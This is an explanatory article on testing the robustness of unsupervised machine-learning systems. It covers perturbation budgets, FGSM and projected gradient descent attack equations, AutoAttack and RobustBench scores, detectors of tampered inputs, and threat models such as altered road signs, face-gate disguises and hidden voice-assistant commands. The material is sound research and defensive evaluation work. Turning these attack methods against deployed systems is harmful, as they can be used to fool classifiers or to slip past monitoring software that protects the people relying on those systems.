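# Artificial perturbations and realistic changes in testing the robustness of machine-learning systems that run without human supervision

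## Robustness tests and systems that run without supervision

A robustness test checks whether a machine-learning system still answers or acts correctly after someone changes its input. The tester takes an input that the system handles correctly, such as a photograph of a stop sign, adds noise, fog or a sticker, and runs the system again. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. They run these tests because a system that scores well on ordinary data often performs worse in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. In development it performed as well as certified ophthalmologists. In a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs, because staff had taken them in poor light.

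Fully automated systems act on their outputs with no person checking the inputs or approving the action first. The best-known robustness tests use input changes too small for a person to notice, and researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible way to test a system whose inputs nobody looks at.

### Models, correct answers and robustness

To build a machine-learning model, engineers collect inputs, pair each one with its correct answer (the label), and use a training program to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained model then produces answers for new inputs. The correct answer always comes from outside the model. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) relies on experts or accurate physical measurement for the correct answer and explicitly rules out the average onlooker.

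Just calling a model "robust" omits most of what a reader needs to know. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness in four parts: what should stay stable, what varies, the range over which it varies, and how much instability users can tolerate. For a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images, these might be its accuracy in use, the images it receives, the X-ray machines in a given group of hospitals, and a drop in accuracy of two percentage points.

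The range of a robustness test is its perturbation set, which is all the changes to an input that the test allows. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), a theoretical study of how many examples a robust learner needs, writes this set as a map U that assigns each input x a collection U(x) of allowed versions. A model is robust at x if it gives the correct answer for every version in U(x). These versions need not look like x. The paper's main theorem is that, for any U, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

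### One model, several verdicts

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) tested models against twelve kinds of change to pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One kind limits the straight-line distance between the old and new pixel values (the L2 distance). Another lets every pixel value change, but none by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255 (the L∞ distance). Others include moving the pixels slightly, so that the picture warps, and shifting its colours. For each kind, an algorithm searched for a damaging version of the picture within the limit. The table compares two models that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on such damaging versions so that the model learns to resist them. One had trained on L2 changes and the other on L∞ changes. The figures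 are for robust accuracy, the percentage of test pictures that each model still labelled correctly.

| Allowed change | Model trained on L2 changes | Model trained on L∞ changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 85.5 |
| L2 | 70.0 | 59.4 |
| L∞ | 29.4 | 51.0 |
| Small warps | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Colour shifts | 33.7 | 56.3 |
| Worst of all twelve kinds | 0.1 | 1.3 |

A tester who allowed only L2 changes would prefer the first model. The order reverses with L∞ changes, and both models fail almost completely under small warps. Each figure is correct for its own perturbation set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, treats the choice of distance and limit as part of the modelling assumption because different sets encode different notions of "small".

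The same holds for text. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, tested a small language model that labels reviews as positive or negative, using about 200 short reviews. The model kept its label every time they swapped in synonyms (such as "great" for "good"), for 98.5% of reviews after typing errors, and for 96.5% after a change of word order. When they inserted "not", which should reverse the label, the model changed its answer in only 28.5% of cases. Templates inserted the "not" automatically, so some of the unchanged labels may come from sentences whose meaning did not cleanly reverse. Even so, a test limited to the three harmless changes would have given this model a nearly perfect score.

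### Valid changes

The inserted "not" also shows that a change is valid for a test only if the tester knows the correct answer after the change, whether that answer stays the same or flips. Most tests rely on the simpler case, in which it stays the same. For example, Borji's definition of an adversarial example allows any change that preserves the correct answer but makes the model's answer wrong, including rotation, scaling and blur.

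Strong changes to an input can destroy the evidence for the correct answer, in which case a wrong answer reflects a flaw in the test rather than in the model. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with decision models, which return a choice or a score directly and which companies use in automated workflows such as routing customer requests. Their edits to the text inputs of one such model, Jev, caused at least one wrong decision on 69.7% of the samples it had previously answered correctly (the attack success rate). They then gave the edited inputs, without the expected answers, to two other language models. When they counted only the edits after which both models still found the expected answer, the rate fell to 36.6%. The true rate could be higher, because an edit that misleads Jev may also mislead the checkers when the evidence is still there,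 or lower, because both checkers may agree on an answer that a person would dispute.

A valid change is still unrealistic if it could not occur where the system is used. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) describes a classifier that detects malicious software from pictures made from a file's bytes. The test treated these pictures like ordinary photographs, rotating them by up to ten degrees, cropping them, blanking out rectangles and adding noise. The system makes each picture itself from the file it receives, so an attacker never supplies a rotated one, and hardly any of the altered pictures would correspond to a program that runs.

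### Four distinctions

The literature on robustness often runs together four pairs of terms, each of which answers a different question about a change or a failure.

A person or a search algorithm chooses an adversarial change to make the system fail, whereas natural changes such as fog, glare and wear arise without intent. Failure rates under the two can differ greatly. On film-review sentences, Lan and colleagues first tried four machine-written paraphrases per sentence, produced without any feedback from Jev. After label checks, these caused an error on 1% of the samples. An algorithm that searched for damaging edits to individual characters succeeded on 59%, but across four datasets it averaged almost 5,800 queries to Jev per input. A low failure rate under unplanned changes is therefore little evidence that a system can withstand a determined attacker. Nor does a high failure rate under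 search provide an estimate of how often unplanned changes will cause errors.

A change is imperceptible if people cannot tell it from no change under stated viewing conditions. Many authors define adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, including Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) in their survey *A.I. Robustness*. The habit goes back to demonstrations such as the two panda photographs, reproduced in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that look identical but can receive different labels. But an adversarial sticker on a road sign is plainly visible, and ordinary software alters images without hostile intent, sometimes invisibly. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness adjustment,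 and found them generally non-robust.

Synthetic and recorded inputs differ in how the tester obtained them. A program computes a synthetic blur, while a recorded blur comes from an out-of-focus camera. Researchers call synthetic degradations corruptions. Whether an input is synthetic or recorded is independent of intent. The dim photographs from the Thai clinics are recorded and natural, while the picture spam that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reproduce in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* is recorded and adversarial, since real spammers made it to evade filters. Benchmarks tend to cover only one combination of source and intent. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, contrasts RobustBench, which standardises tests against adversarial changes, with WILDS, which covers shifts in the data, such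 as a change in the groups of people the data describe.

Testers can look for component failures, where one model's output is wrong, or system failures, where the complete system misbehaves. Lan and colleagues state that their benchmark covers individual decisions but not their effects in a complete workflow. Either kind of failure can occur without the other. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop-sign detectors miss some ordinary signs, so the designers of a driverless car must already build controls that cope with a miss. They also describe a knocked-over sign. A detector that reports no standing sign has arguably made no mistake, but a car that relies on it may drive straight through the junction.

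### Where people stand

A person can inspect inputs before a system acts on them, supervise its actions with the power to stop them, be affected by those actions, or review the records afterwards. Inspectors and supervisors can prevent a wrong action. Affected people may notice an error only when it harms them, and reviewers can correct it only after the fact. A fully automated system may still have many affected people and reviewers, so "unsupervised" does not mean that no people are involved.

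Human reviewers still matter when software reads number plates from traffic cameras. Gilmer and colleagues note that staff can look at the photographs later and that a driver can contest the fine in court. A driver therefore gains little from a plate that fools only the software.

In a driverless car, nobody inspects the camera images before the car responds to them. A safety driver, if there is one, supervises the car's actions. Without one, the car's actions affect passengers, pedestrians and other drivers with no supervision, and investigators may study the logs after a crash. Realistic changes in what the cameras record include road signs blown over by the wind and, in an example from Gilmer and colleagues, pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs.

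A malware filter blocks or admits files, and the computer's owner bears the consequences without ever reading the bytes. It therefore hardly matters whether a person could notice a change to a file. The malware's author can change any part of the file as long as the malware still works. Other classifiers sort samples that have already done damage and send each to the right expert, who can catch a classification error.

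A face-verification gate compares a camera image with stored photographs and opens if it finds a match. Gilmer and colleagues consider a guard who must compare the matched photograph with the person at the gate before approving entry, so the attacker needs a disguise that fools both the software and the guard. They also describe guards who do not know the faces on a list of banned people and watch only for suspicious behaviour; any disguise that looks like an ordinary face will get past them. With no guard, the attacker can use anything that fools the software. The camera and the model could be identical in all three cases. Gilmer and colleagues offered these scenarios in 2018 as sketches, so anyone testing an actual gate has to find out whether it has a guard and what the guard checks.

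### The dispute

Much of the research measures robustness with norm-bounded perturbations, which are changes to an input whose size, measured by a distance such as L2 or L∞, stays below a fixed limit called the budget (ε). Defenders of this method are right that it makes the test exact and repeatable. If the budget is small enough, the changed input keeps its original label, so nobody has to label it again, and a failure exposes a real flaw in what the model has learned. Critics grant much of this. Borji credits the work with "invaluable insights", and Gilmer and colleagues accept small perturbations as a subject for basic research. But the critics are also right that changes caused by weather or made by practical attackers need not stay within the budget, that an error after a visible change does just as much harm, and that a fully automated system has no human inspector who might notice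 an attack. The two sides have yet to settle how much a result inside the budget reveals about changes outside it.

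## Running the standard test with small perturbations

In the standard test, the tester chooses a norm to measure how much an input has changed and sets a limit on that change. The tester then runs an algorithm that searches within the limit for the most damaging perturbation of each input, trying to make the model fail, and reports the robust accuracy.

Researchers developed the test on image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change could make a network mislabel a picture. The same change could fool a second network that had learned from different pictures, so it was not a quirk of one training run. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives their search as a minimisation:

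minimise ‖x − x′‖₂² subject to C(x′) = t

Here x is the original picture, x′ the changed one, C(x′) the network's label for x′, and t a wrong label chosen in advance. The computation was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead fixed the size of the change and then computed a damaging change of that size in one step. Most tests today still fix the size of the change first.

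### Distance and budget

To a program, a picture is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the tester adds to the picture. The perturbation set contains every δ that satisfies

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

where p names the distance and ε is the budget. The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the customary budgets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

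| Distance | What it measures | CIFAR-10 budget | ImageNet budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many numbers change | No standard | No standard |
| L1 | The sum of all the changes, ignoring sign | 12 | 40 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| L∞ | The largest single change | 8/255 | 4/255 |

An attacker with an L0 budget can change a few numbers by any amount, while one with an L∞ budget can change every number slightly. For example, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a pixel value of 100, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, to become anything from 92 to 108. These distances are a poor guide to whether a person could see the change.

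Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to doing such tests properly, write the quantity of interest as the average worst-case loss:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ such that D(x, x′) ≤ ε

E is the average over test inputs x with correct labels y, f is the model, D is the distance, and L is a penalty for wrong answers. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the robust accuracy is 1 minus the result.

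Nobody can find that maximum by trying every allowed perturbation. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, contains 150,528 numbers. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each number can take up to 17 values, so one picture has up to 17^150,528 allowed versions. Testers therefore need a search method that finds damaging versions quickly.

### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model favours wrong answers. With the model held fixed, a program can use the same mathematics to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each number in the picture, this gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose a little.

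Goodfellow and colleagues used only the signs of these rates. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss and θ denotes the model's parameters. With a perturbation budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the method made one network mislabel 89.4% of the perturbed images.

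A single large step can miss, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the original picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture, and move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any number has moved more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
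4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and count a success if the model gives a wrong label.

For the L∞ distance, steps 2 and 3 amount to

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) )

where Π is the setting-back operation. According to Carlini and colleagues, such attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255, though some models have needed a million. They also recommend at least ten random starting points.

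Both methods need full knowledge of the model, which researchers call white-box access. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume white-box access, because a defence that relies on a secret design may fail once somebody learns it.

### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows why the direction of a change matters so much. Suppose the model multiplies each of 150,528 input numbers by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. The budget allows each input number to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314.

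To raise the output as far as possible, an attacker increases every number that has a positive weight and decreases every number that has a negative one. Each number then contributes 0.001 × 0.0314, a negligible amount, but all the contributions point the same way:

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314 ≈ 4.7

Now let a coin toss decide whether each number goes up or down by the same 0.0314. Most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

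√150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.012

The attacker's change therefore has about 388 times the effect of the noise, although the two are the same size by every distance in the table. If the model's label depended on whether the output was above zero, and a picture scored 3, the attacker could easily flip the label, but random noise almost never would. The worst change has less effect when there are fewer inputs. With the same weights and a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 numbers, it would move the output by less than 0.1.

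Goodfellow and colleagues derived the general form of this result. For n inputs with weights of average size m, the output can move by ε·m·n. They also tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM, which finds the exact worst-case change for such a model, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A further experiment confirmed that random noise has little in common with the worst case. When they retrained the network with the 89.4% error rate on FGSM examples, its error on such examples fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%.

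Deep networks are not linear, however, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they bend more sharply along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The arithmetic still shows how a large number of tiny changes can combine, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

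Any single attack may fail on a model for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. AutoAttack, the most widely used test program, therefore runs four. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random, using the model's outputs but not its gradients. Pictures that survive one attack go on to the next.

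The leaderboard RobustBench applies AutoAttack to many models under the same conditions. Its founding paper, *RobustBench* (2020), explains that this was needed because errors in researchers' own evaluations often made their models look more robust than they were. The best-known list covers CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows four of the 99 entries on RobustBench as of April 2026, with results as percentages of test images.

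| Model | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Model built to allow proofs, 2020 | 44.73 | 32.64 |
| Leader, published 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The leading model was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. It mislabels about 6% of the pictures without an attack and another 20% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%.

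Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that these scores are upper limits. When an attack finds no damaging change, a better attack may still find one. The true robust accuracy of the leading model is therefore 73.71% or lower.

### The case for the test

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons to measure robustness in this way, and all three hold even if no person looks at the inputs.

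One reason to run the test is security. People will attack a system if they gain from its mistakes, for example by getting malware past a filter, so its designers should find the weaknesses first. This is the weakest reason for limiting the test to small perturbations, because attackers such as malware authors need not keep their changes small. Carlini and colleagues accept this, and also doubt that many real attackers have a financial motive to confuse driverless cars.

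Another reason is to find rare failures. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A tester who tries a million random cases has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but a search for the worst case might find one. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a determined search finds nothing, the system is unlikely to fail by chance either. This is a strong argument for testing an unattended system this way, since it may handle a billion inputs with nobody there to catch the one failure, but the argument holds only for changes within the perturbation set.

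The remaining reason is scientific. Models match or exceed people on many image collections, yet small changes that people hardly notice can make the same models do no better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues think this suggests that machines and people reach their decisions differently, and they treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that after more than a decade of work, networks were still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

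Carlini and colleagues concede that the limits on perturbation size match real threats poorly. They argue that a model that cannot withstand even these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. On this view, a bad score is evidence that a model is not robust, but a good score is not enough to show that it is. They offer this argument as a judgement, not an experimental result, so it needs separate evidence.

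The test also needs no new photographs and only modest computation. Scionis and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, and AutoAttack with an L∞ budget needed about 190 passes through the model per picture for the weakest models and about 6,700 for the most robust. Because the test is repeatable, two laboratories that use the same distance and budget can compare their results directly.

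Testers can sometimes prove a lower limit on a model's score, which attacks alone cannot provide. For the third model in the table, a mathematical proof guarantees that no change within the budget can alter the correct label on 32.24% of the test pictures. AutoAttack puts the upper limit at 32.64%, so the true score lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points. The drawback is that the model is wrong on more than half of the unchanged pictures. Carlini and colleagues also point out that such a proof covers only the pictures in the test, not new ones the system receives.

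### How scores come out too high

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM, which its inventors designed as a demonstration, not a serious test. A model can learn to defeat it through gradient masking, in which the gradient around each picture stops pointing towards damaging changes even though those changes still exist. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find them. The drop in error from 89.4% to 17.9% that Goodfellow and colleagues achieved may therefore overstate what their network had learned, because they measured it with the same one-step attack they had used in training.

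AutoAttack is much more reliable, but it can still overestimate a model's robustness. RobustBench lists the lowest known score from any attack beside AutoAttack's, and for some models the two differ. One model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but it contained a component that disrupted the gradients. When testers replaced this component with a smooth approximation while computing the gradients, the score fell to 73.10% and the model dropped to second place. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reused damaging changes they had found on the older model it was based on. A third model's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after testers made further attempts from new starting points, most of them with Square Attack.

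Anyone judging a finished test can look for signs of such trouble without running a single attack. They follow from simple logic, because an attacker with more options can never do worse if the search is good enough. Carlini and colleagues list several:

- PGD should succeed at least as often as FGSM, because it can take many steps where FGSM takes one.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks. If a gradient-free attack does better, the model is probably masking its gradients.
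- A larger budget should never lower the success rate. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into plain grey, so no model should then do better than guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the search stopped too early.

They also ask testers to count a picture as robust only if it survives every attack. Separate averages for each attack don't show which pictures survive one attack but fail under another.

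An attack can succeed less often when it has more options. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used a version of PGD to attack an ImageNet model with a fixed L1 budget of 20. With no further restriction, the attack succeeded on 63.50% of the pictures that the model had labelled correctly. When they also limited the change to any single number in a picture to 32/255, it succeeded on 78.75%. Every change allowed under the stricter rule was also allowed under the looser one, so the first attack had missed changes that would have fooled the model. A tester who ran only the first attack would have reported that 36.5% of these pictures were safe, when the true figure was at most 21.25%.

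Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to limited searching, and a check on a different ImageNet model fits that explanation. On that model, the restricted attack led by 4 percentage points after one run and by 2 after five. The remaining gap may mean that even five runs were not enough.

### One budget or a whole curve

Even a perfect search gives the robust accuracy at only one budget. Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 that testers plot it across the whole range, but the leaderboards still rank models at a single point. Scionis and colleagues define the full curve as

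ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs for which d(x) > ε

where d(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the model mislabel x. To estimate it, they return to the kind of search that Szegedy and colleagues used, which looks for the smallest damaging change to each picture. One search per picture then gives a point for every budget at once.

In a test of 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, some of the curves of robust accuracy against perturbation budget crossed. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 71.1% and another 58.9%, but the second overtook the first at larger budgets. Across AutoAttack rankings at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under the L2 distance, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞.

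The customary L∞ budgets are more reliable for ranking models than the headline numbers suggest. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models whose L∞ curves crossed beyond the customary budget, so most of the reordering under L∞ presumably happens at smaller budgets. The choice of distance affected the rankings more. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the one that ranked first under L∞ ranked 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. Its robust accuracy was 66.5% at the customary L∞ budget and 9.1% at the customary L1 budget.

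More searching can only lower a measured curve, so a tester can reject weak models early. If a new model's curve after a short search is already below the established model's curve after a long one, searching further will not raise it. Scionis and colleagues show a case in which 4,000 passes per picture were enough for a comparison that would otherwise have taken 12,000.

Their method does not replace AutoAttack everywhere. Over the whole curve, their combined attacks matched or beat it on at least 10 of 13 new models for each distance that AutoAttack covers. At the single usual L∞ budget, they did so on only five, although the average difference was just 0.2 percentage points. All their attacks follow gradients, so they cannot fairly test a model that masks its gradients. The paper ranks models by the area under each curve, which avoids choosing a budget but again hides whether a model is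 strong against small changes or large ones. It advises testers to look at the part of the curve that matters for their use.

### Whether the benchmark suits practical use

Another objection is that the leaderboard's budget is too large. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so heavily that simple software can detect the attack. In a system without human inspectors, such software might be the only check on the inputs.

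Lorenz and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers with no defence, attacked them with AutoAttack and five other methods, and built a detector. The detector uses a Fourier transform to split each picture into coarse and fine patterns. A standard classifier trained on clean and attacked examples then decides whether somebody has tampered with the picture. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model and escaped the detector. They repeated the experiment with smaller limits on the size of the perturbation. The table gives the results, as percentages, for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

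| Budget (L∞) | CIFAR-10: fooled the model | CIFAR-10: also escaped detection | ImageNet: fooled the model | ImageNet: also escaped detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 4/255 | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 19.3 |
| 2/255 | 94.4 | 9.8 | 100 | 40.0 |
| 1/255 | 56.4 | 14.9 | 99.95 | 54.6 |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1 | 9.6 | 98.4 | 54.4 |

At the leaderboard's budget, the detector caught all of AutoAttack's attacks on CIFAR-10. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two methods that look for the smallest change that works, also fooled the CIFAR-10 model every time, but they escaped the detector in 53% and 43% of cases, respectively. As the ImageNet pictures grew from 32 to 128 pixels across, the share of AutoAttack's attacks that escaped the detector fell from 11% to 0.7%, while DeepFool's stayed near 50%. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small pictures at this budget may not carry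 over to practical systems.

The figures support a narrower conclusion, that the problem lies more in the budget than in the attack. FGSM and PGD at the same budget were just as easy to detect on CIFAR-10 as AutoAttack. With a budget of 1/255, AutoAttack still fooled the ImageNet model almost every time, and this detector did no better than chance. A second detector, which used the model's internal signals as well as the picture, missed only 5.7% of those attacks.

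The choice of undefended models also matters. An attacker does not need perturbations of 8/255 against a model that already fails at 2/255, but most models on the leaderboard were trained to resist perturbations of 8/255.

More seriously, none of the attacks tried to avoid the detector. Carlini and colleagues consider such tests of very limited use, because an attacker who knows about a detector will search for changes that fool both it and the model. The success measure also leaves out false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the published detection scores imply that for every hundred attacked pictures the detector flagged, it also flagged about eight clean ones. An unattended system would need a safe way to handle those.

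*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack. It cites this work as one reason. The other is that AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. Weaker attacks spread the scores out, but a model may then score high because the attack searched poorly as easily as because the model is robust. Testing with a smaller perturbation budget, or plotting accuracy across budgets, would separate the models while keeping the stronger attack.

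## Deciding whether a change must escape human notice

Testers often justify a small perturbation budget by saying that a real attack would have to go unnoticed. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a study of attacks on text classifiers, calls this "necessary". Asking people whether they notice each change is slow and expensive, so researchers limit a substitute measure, such as the number of words that differ. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) gives the usual reason for the requirement, which is that people spot a visible attack right away and can correct it, while an invisible one gets past even someone watching the inputs.

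Other researchers never accepted that a change must be imperceptible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that this requirement would rule out adversarial examples for humans, because changing what a person takes a picture to show means changing what that person perceives. The requirement did not come from security work either. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, note that early attacks on spam filters could alter every character of an email, while later papers would allow perhaps a few. The tight limits began with work on neural networks, where researchers were surprised by how small a change was enough.

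### The argument from the missing observer

For a fully automated system, the case against the requirement has four steps:

1. A change has to escape notice only if somebody would otherwise notice it and could act before the system does harm.
2. In a fully automated system, nobody checks the inputs or approves the action first.
3. An attacker can therefore use visible changes.
4. A test that allows only unnoticeable changes leaves those attacks out.

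For natural changes the argument is shorter still, since fog and dirt have no reason to hide.

Borji's first case is an attacker who replaces a clean traffic sign with an altered one to mislead a driverless car. The usual reason for making the alteration invisible is that a passer-by would otherwise report it. Borji replies that nobody can police every input, especially when a model runs at scale, and that the attacker can wait until no one is watching. The second case is a system that verifies faces in millions of images, where hiring someone to check each face would defeat the purpose of automating the job.

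Borji says only that an observer will not always be present, and Serban and colleagues say only that no human will supervise the model "in most cases". Neither Borji nor Serban and colleagues count how many deployed systems have a human check. But the argument can still hold if supervision is only sometimes absent, because an attacker who can choose when to attack needs only one gap.

The standard definition counts x′ as an adversarial version of x if

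D(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ y

where D is the distance, f the model and y the correct answer. Borji replaces it with

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

where g gives the correct answer for any input, and the model was right about x to begin with. The distance limit has gone, but the definition still leaves out meaningless patterns that a model confidently labels as objects, and Borji recommends testing for those separately.

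Borji widened the definition to make the problem harder, hoping to push researchers towards new kinds of model. The paper also suggests plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the change, from invisible to extreme, as psychologists do when they measure how well people detect a stimulus. The standard test covers only the small changes on that curve. Borji suspects that visible changes cause more errors in practice than invisible ones, but offers no figures.

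### Five kinds of attacker

Even when a change need not escape human notice, an attacker may still be limited in what they can submit. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that no person can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match that must get past copyright software |
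| Any input that looks or sounds genuine to a person | A harmless-sounding advertisement that gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | A spam email that must still deliver its advertisement |
| Anything | Whatever a thief shows to a stolen phone that unlocks for its owner's face |

Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers will notice the change but tolerate it because they want to watch the match. The attack on a voice assistant could belong in either of two rows, because the command has to sound innocent if someone is in the room, but the attacker can use any sound that works if the house is empty.

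A distance limit applies only when the attacker starts from an original input, and just the first two rows of the table include one. A spammer may write a message from scratch, which leaves no original to measure a distance from, so a distance limit does not describe the attacker's situation even roughly.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that somebody would want to attack and where the attack had to be indistinguishable from the original, but they could not find a compelling one. They also examined the examples other papers used to justify small changes. The most common was a stop sign that an attacker alters subtly to make driverless cars crash. Making such a sign takes expertise and effort, and it may not work on the car's system. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and at any distance.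 An attacker could also put a bag over the sign.

The comparison is a good reason to think that attackers are unlikely to use a subtly altered sign. It is less helpful to someone testing a sign classifier, because a fallen sign is a problem for the whole car rather than for the classifier.

An attacker who may submit anything might not need to change an input. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack," in which the attacker sends ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Training a model to resist small changes can make this attack easier. On the RobustBench list, the 2018 model with adversarial training mislabels more than twice as many unchanged pictures as the model with ordinary training. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with this emphasis in a separate passage. He argues that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy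 to find and repeat, and FGSM finds them in most undefended models with a single step. Which consideration matters more depends on how often the system meets attackers, which a tester has to estimate for each system.

### Replies

Most automated systems have people around them, even when nobody inspects the inputs. Passers-by see a defaced road sign, a maintenance crew replaces it, and auditors read the logs. This weakens the second premise for objects in public places. But noticing the sign helps only the cars that arrive after somebody has fixed it, and no passer-by sees a file sent straight to a server.

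Auditors protect a system if they can undo its actions, and an invisible change may then even be a disadvantage to the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a cheque altered so that software reads a larger amount than a person does. A bank teller who looks at the image will notice the mismatch, so an ordinary forgery that fools both would be a better choice. Similarly, a driver would do better to use fake mud or a clear spray that overexposes the photograph than to alter a number plate so that only the software misreads it, because the mud and spray also stop the staff who review the pictures from reading the plate.

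Another reply is that stealth helps an attacker even when no one inspects the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may work for longer before anyone discovers it and is easier to deny afterwards, and Serban and colleagues agree about the extra time. These advantages give an attacker reason to prefer a subtle change, but the attacker can still use an obvious one if no subtle change works. Testers should therefore consider stealth when estimating how long an attack might last, not when setting the limits of the perturbation set.

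Software can also do the inspector's job, so an unattended system may still reject strange inputs. But a limit based on human eyesight poorly describes what software rejects. One of the detectors that Lorenz and colleagues tested caught most attacks whose changes were far too small for a person to see. A tester should therefore treat the monitoring software as part of the system under test.

Defenders of the standard test can also appeal to logic. If S and T are perturbation sets and T contains everything in S, then

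robust accuracy over T ≤ robust accuracy over S

A model that fails under small changes also fails under any larger set of changes that includes them. If its robust accuracy is 44% within the usual budget, it cannot do better than 44% when the attacker has more options. The standard test is therefore useful for rejecting models.

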